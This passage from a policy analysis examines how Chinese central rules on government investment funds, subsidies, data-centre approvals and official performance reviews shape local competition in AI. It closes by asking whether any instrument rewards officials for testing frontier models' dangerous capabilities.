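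Xi had himself encouraged the rush in September 2023, when he called for "new quality productive forces" and local leaders hurried to invest in the industries this seemed to cover. Fu reports that the Party secretary of Guangxi, which has little AI industry, declared that the region "cannot be absent" from AI. This was a safe thing to say because superiors reward officials who comply promptly with central priorities.

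In August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, said the agency would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" in AI, Fortune reported. But he was explaining an AI+ action plan that the government had published earlier that week, so local leaders heard that they should all promote AI, but not all in the same way.

The provinces' plans through 2030 partly reflect this, since fewer than a third support general-purpose large models. But nobody has published a comparable count from before Xi's remark, so it is unclear whether the remark changed any province's plans. Most provinces still plan to improve their computing infrastructure, although computing power was one of the three things Xi complained about.

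### What Document No. 1 changed

The General Office of the State Council (2025) issued the main rules for government funds in January 2025, before Xi's question, as that year's Document No. 1. The rules are aimed at local leaders who use funds to lure companies from other places, and at officials who avoid risk because they fear blame for losses.

The document bans governments from setting up funds to attract investment to their area, but only "encourages" them to reduce or drop local reinvestment requirements. County governments must "strictly control" new funds, and a county or district rich enough to justify one needs approval from a higher level of government. A government should not normally run two funds in the same industry.

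Some of these rules are easier for higher-level officials to check than others. They can check whether a county fund has approval, but to decide whether a city set up a fund "to attract investment", they have to judge the city's motives. A city can call its fund a robotics fund and still expect every company that takes the money to open an office there.

The document also says evaluators should not judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year. It encourages rules that protect managers from blame if they did their work properly. Under such rules, an official whose fund made money overall would no longer have to explain each failed investment.

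Chongqing adopted much of this in February 2026. Under its fund rules, a county needs the city's approval for a new fund, and no district or county may put money into one until it can cover basic public services, wages and interest on its debts. The city also promises to be more tolerant of losses by venture funds. However, separate requirements apply when a state-owned company starts a fund with its own money. The company makes the decision and reports it to the state-asset regulator, so a county might still be able to invest through a company it owns.

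Reinvestment requirements have proved more durable. Local governments are phasing them out and looking instead at whether a fund strengthens local supply chains or brings in skilled people, according to Caixin Global's *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (2026). But the fund rules that Huangpu, a wealthy district in central Shanghai, revised in July 2026 still require investment agreements to include reinvestment terms. The rules do not set a ratio, so the requirement may be mild. They also let the district leave a fund early if policy priorities change and the fund no longer fits them, which conflicts with Document No. 1's call for "patient capital".

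### How the 2026 rules score a fund

On 12 January 2026 the NDRC and three ministries issued rules on what government funds should invest in. Each province must draw up a list of priority industries and can normally change it only once a year. The NDRC also introduced a scoring system, and the table shows some of its criteria for local funds, as described by the rating agency Lianhe. Judging by the weights, the total is 100 points.

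| Criterion | Most points | How a fund earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the province's priority industries | 10 | At least 90% of its money; below 50% scores nothing |
| Investment in emerging industries and other favoured areas | 10 | In proportion to the share of its capital invested there |
| Patience | 5 | At least 70% in early or small companies, or an average holding period of five years |
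| Reinvestment | 3 | No requirement; a ratio above 1.5 scores nothing |
| Relocation | 3 | No condition that a company move its registration |

The scores discourage funds from luring companies away from other places, but they give more points for investing in favoured industries, which Huanqiu reports include generative AI. A city fund that invests only in AI, makes every company move there and requires reinvestment of twice the money it puts in would lose all six points for reinvestment and relocation. It could still earn all 20 points in the first two rows if AI is on the province's list. Ningbo's 120% requirement is below the threshold of 1.5 times, so a fund would lose at most three points for it.

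The lists may do little to prevent duplication either. Provinces approve their own lists and file them with the NDRC, and the rules don't prevent all 31 from including AI. A department that wants to start a fund must ask the planning agency at its own level for an opinion, but that agency answers to the same local leaders. To prevent "blind" copying, the rules also require careful assessment of investments, even in favoured industries, but they don't specify how much copying is too much.

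It is also unclear how much a bad score will hurt a fund. *Govt funds for investment in reform focus* (Ouyang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the NDRC will link the results to funds' credit records and publish them "in an appropriate manner".

Reforms have left redemption clauses largely unchanged. The January rules forbid investments that are disguised loans, and Lianhe expects this to relieve companies of pressure to repay. But the rules ban these deals to stop local governments from adding to their hidden debt, and a founder's promise to buy back shares is a different problem. Chongqing's rules even list share buybacks as one way for a fund to exit an investment early.

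### Fewer county funds, but no less crowding

The State Council went further on 3 June 2026, with an opinion on private investment funds known as Document No. 54. Local financial and securities regulators must now jointly assess new fund managers before they can register. According to Han Kun, only provinces and a few large cities with separate status in national planning may run this assessment, and they cannot delegate it to lower levels of government.

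Caixin Global reports that no private equity or venture capital manager registered that month, for the first time in the system's 12 years. Four registered in July, most of them linked to state companies. In the first half of the year, 18 managers left the register for every one that joined, but the document came out only in June, so it cannot explain most of that imbalance.

The document also effectively stops county governments from launching new funds. Counties can still invest as limited partners, but specialists working for the city choose the investments. This should reduce the number of badly run funds. It does not change what city leaders want from the money, and it leaves independent managers, who might have chosen differently, with a smaller share of the market. State-backed managers already controlled 71% of the capital by mid-2026, although they made up little more than a third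 of managers.

Investment is still concentrated in the same industries. It rose by 32% to 565.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and nearly 68% went into information technology, chips and biotechnology. These totals include money from private investors, who were responding to a worldwide AI boom, so they do not measure local governments' behaviour alone. But Wu Xiaopeng, an executive at a fund under a central state-owned company, told Caixin Global that most of its projects were related to AI and that "emotion is running ahead of evidence."

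The central instruction to invest "early, small and in hard tech" causes part of the problem. Caixin Global found that investment was concentrated in tiny new companies and in enormous deals for AI leaders, while companies in between struggled to raise money.

### Limits on subsidies

If one city pays an AI company 20 million yuan to move from another, output and jobs move with it and the country gains nothing, but the mayor of the city that paid can still report a success. China's fair competition rules are meant to stop this. Since August 2024, officials have had to review draft policies for harm to competition, and subsidies for particular companies need a basis in national law or the State Council's approval. In January 2025, an NDRC guideline again barred localities from exceeding national limits when they offer money, tax breaks or cheap land to attract investment, according to Huanqiu.

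The review has two weaknesses. The agency that drafts a policy, or the market regulator at the same level of government, reviews it, so the reviewers usually share a superior with the policy's supporters. The rules also exempt policies that promote scientific and technological progress, provided that no alternative would do less harm and the policy has a time limit. Many AI subsidies could probably qualify. In spring 2026 the national market regulator consulted on changes that would make the reviews more binding.

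The central government is also drawing up clearer prohibitions. On 13 March 2026, days after several districts announced subsidies for OpenClaw, the State Council discussed a "negative list" of subsidies that local governments may not give, CGTN (2026) reported. In August a deputy finance minister said the ministry and other agencies had set up a national system for this list, according to Yicai. The system is meant to prevent new illegal subsidies and deal with existing ones case by case. It is unclear whether the list covers compute vouchers, which the NDRC endorsed in 2023.

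Enforcement has increased, but the cases are few for a country of China's size. The market regulator opened 96 investigations in 2025 into officials who had misused their powers to restrict competition, or about three per province, according to China Daily's *China to further address antitrust and market fairness in 2026* (2026). Caixin Global's *China Intensifies Crackdown on Illicit Local Tax Incentives* (2026) reported in March that a yearlong tax campaign had passed 389 leads to local tax bureaus and pushed governments to cancel or revise illegal agreements. Neither figure separates out AI cases. In an April commentary in a state newspaper, *Vigorously guard against the chaos of attracting investment*, Jin (2026) complained that competition for investment had intensified that year and that some places were still offering illegal subsidies.

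### Approvals for data centres

Mayors have little reason to hold back on data centres if the central government only advises them to, so the NDRC has tightened approval requirements for new projects. Wang reports that developers or governments have scrapped more than 100 projects. She does not say how many failed to get approval and how many ran out of money or customers, so the number is only weak evidence that the new requirements work.

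The central government wants to change the location and type of new data centres rather than reduce their number. The national five-year plan adopted in March 2026 (printed in Hubei Daily, 2026) calls for "orderly" construction concentrated in national hubs. Other places may build "moderately" where users need very fast responses. The plan also proposes studying very large AI clusters, which would suit frontier developers much better than scattered municipal centres. It encourages governments to buy or rent computing services, so a city that cannot get approval to build could still support AI by renting them.

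Cities still compete on computing capacity. Approval requirements can block a particular building, but Chongqing's officials, for example, still have a target of five times as much AI computing by 2030.

### National funds that work through the regions

The central government could avoid these problems by investing in AI companies itself. It has two main funds for this. In January 2025 the MIIT and the finance ministry set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI companies, from suppliers of computing and data to makers of robots. Less than a year later, the NDRC and the finance ministry launched a 100-billion-yuan venture capital fund, which also covers other technologies.

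The AI fund can bypass cities altogether, as it did when it bought shares directly in DeepSeek.

The venture capital fund invests through three regional funds, one for Beijing and its surroundings, one for the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai and one for the Greater Bay Area, which includes Shenzhen. These invest in smaller funds, which usually have private managers. Wang puts the size of each regional fund at 30 to 47 billion yuan. If those are roughly the sizes of the smallest and largest, the three together exceed 100 billion yuan, so some of their money must come from other investors.

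Document No. 1 encourages national funds to invest in local ones or to set up joint funds with them, taking local strengths into account. A fund that covers several provinces has less reason than a city fund to insist that a company move from Hangzhou to Shanghai. But if local governments supply some of the fund's money, they may still ask for something in return.

National money is also too scarce to replace local money. The two funds' 160 billion yuan equals about 2.5% of the 6.44 trillion yuan promised to industrial and venture guidance funds by the end of 2024. The latest phase of the national semiconductor fund is more than twice as large, at 344 billion yuan. The venture fund is more likely to help places that already have strong AI companies than poorer provinces, because all seven frontier developers are in two of its three regions, around Beijing and in the Yangtze River Delta.

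### A campaign to change how officials are judged

Restrictions on funds and subsidies do not change officials' ambitions. In 2026 the Party tried to do that with a five-month campaign on the "correct view of governance performance", which began in late February and was aimed mainly at leaders at county level and above. The Party chose the timing because local leadership teams at every level were due to change. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), reporters for Xinhua, write that the centre sent out 12 guidance teams and that localities and other bodies sent 2,084 inspection teams.

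Under the campaign, officials were told to put public welfare and long-term results ahead of rapid growth, debt-funded prestige projects and false statistics. One of its official warnings about venture capital involves a county with annual revenue of 300 to 400 million yuan. The county borrowed more than 700 million for an investment park that later lost heavily, according to China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance*. The campaign also targeted tax rebates that attract shell companies, which do little real business but raise local GDP on paper.

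Beijing was less clear about what would replace growth as a measure of officials' performance. Tang Dajie, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, said in an interview for *China's pivot from GDP obsession sparks cadre confusion, testing local governance* (Chen, 2026) that Beijing had "stopped short of explaining how economic growth appraisal will be overhauled". Many provincial leaders responded by repeating central slogans and promising more technological innovation. The campaign could make AI more attractive to them if building an AI industry counts as good performance and building a new motorway no longer does.

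China Daily's *Impact of Party-wide campaign lauded* (2026) reported that, when the campaign ended, Xi called for different evaluation standards for different kinds of post and place, and for more audits and checks on statistics. He also criticised new leaders who neglect problems left by their predecessors. That criticism addresses one harm from short postings, but it came without published criteria or penalties.

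An official considering a risky AI investment now gets mixed messages. Document No. 1 promises tolerance for honest losses, but inspectors in the campaign are looking for leaders who wasted public money. Until inspectors have excused some real failures, a cautious official will probably prefer companies that other investors have already backed.

Earlier evidence gives little reason to expect quick change. MERICS's *Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry* cites a 2025 review of more than 60 studies, which found that promotion was more strongly correlated with economic performance than with environmental performance, and that social stability had a negligible effect. The review may overstate the role of growth, because Wiebe found errors and fragile results in several of the best-known studies. It also cannot show whether the 2026 campaign has changed who gets promoted.

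### Waste that makes products cheaper

The central government may not want to end local competition completely. Xie argues that competition between local leaders is built into how China is run, so crackdowns curb overinvestment only temporarily before it returns or moves to a new industry. But the companies that survive learn to cut costs and grow quickly, and many then do well abroad.

Wang makes a similar case for AI. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. The price war that followed cut the cost of using models through an API by more than 90%. Model use on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for all of 2024. In March 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a larger share than American models had. The waste was also large,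 since roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in two years.

Wang compares this with electric cars. About 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed, but the survivors could sell good cars at low prices. If AI follows the same path, strict limits on local investment could reduce the competition that makes China's products cheap.

The comparison overstates local governments' role in making models cheap, since Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could cut prices with little or no local government money. City money probably helped some of their competitors keep competing, but much of the waste is in copied industrial parks and small data centres. A half-empty cluster with unsuitable chips does little to make a frontier model cheaper, unlike a car factory that survives a price war and can keep making cheap cars.

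Those who pay for the waste often don't benefit from it. For example, a programmer in Brazil can use a cheap Chinese model while a poor prefecture in Gansu still owes the bank for its data centre. The central government has some reason to tolerate the local losses, because it gains from wide use of Chinese AI and does not directly bear most of them. Wang reports that many people in the industry doubt the state will seriously enforce its campaign against overcapacity.

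The opposing view is that Xi's government has more control than its predecessors. A 2026 report by RAND, a US think tank, describes industrial policy under Xi as more centralised, with tools for disciplining local governments. The near-halt in new county funds fits this view better than the continuing concentration of investment in a few industries does.

### Does any instrument reward officials for safety?

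Central rules on funds, subsidies and data centres mainly address waste, debt and unfair competition. None of the fund-scoring criteria that Lianhe describes gives points for testing an AI model's dangerous capabilities. In the performance campaign, Xi discussed safety in relation to natural disasters and other emergencies. Yang and colleagues report that he called on officials to stop valuing development over safety and disaster relief over prevention.

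China's approach to carbon emissions shows how it could reward officials for preventing harm. In April 2026, the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council introduced an annual assessment of provincial leaders' progress on climate goals. According to MERICS, the assessment uses five main indicators, including total emissions and coal use, and nine supporting ones. A province that misses one main indicator or three supporting ones must propose corrections within 30 days. Officials who fail to comply face disciplinary interviews, and the assessment results count in senior officials' performance reviews.

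Even this may change little. MERICS notes that provinces draft their own annual plans and that China can probably meet one of the main national goals without much extra effort. It expects provincial leaders to keep putting the economy first unless they see colleagues in other provinces punished.

A similar system for frontier risk would need an indicator that superiors can measure. There is no agreed unit for a model's potential to help with a cyberattack, as there is for coal use. One possible indicator is the share of new frontier models that an outside laboratory tests before release. It would matter mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, whose governments could meet it with easy tests, much as some cities met their water targets by falsifying readings. The laboratory would therefore need to be accountable to the central government and choose its own tests. No central agency has published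 a plan to include such an indicator in officials' reviews.
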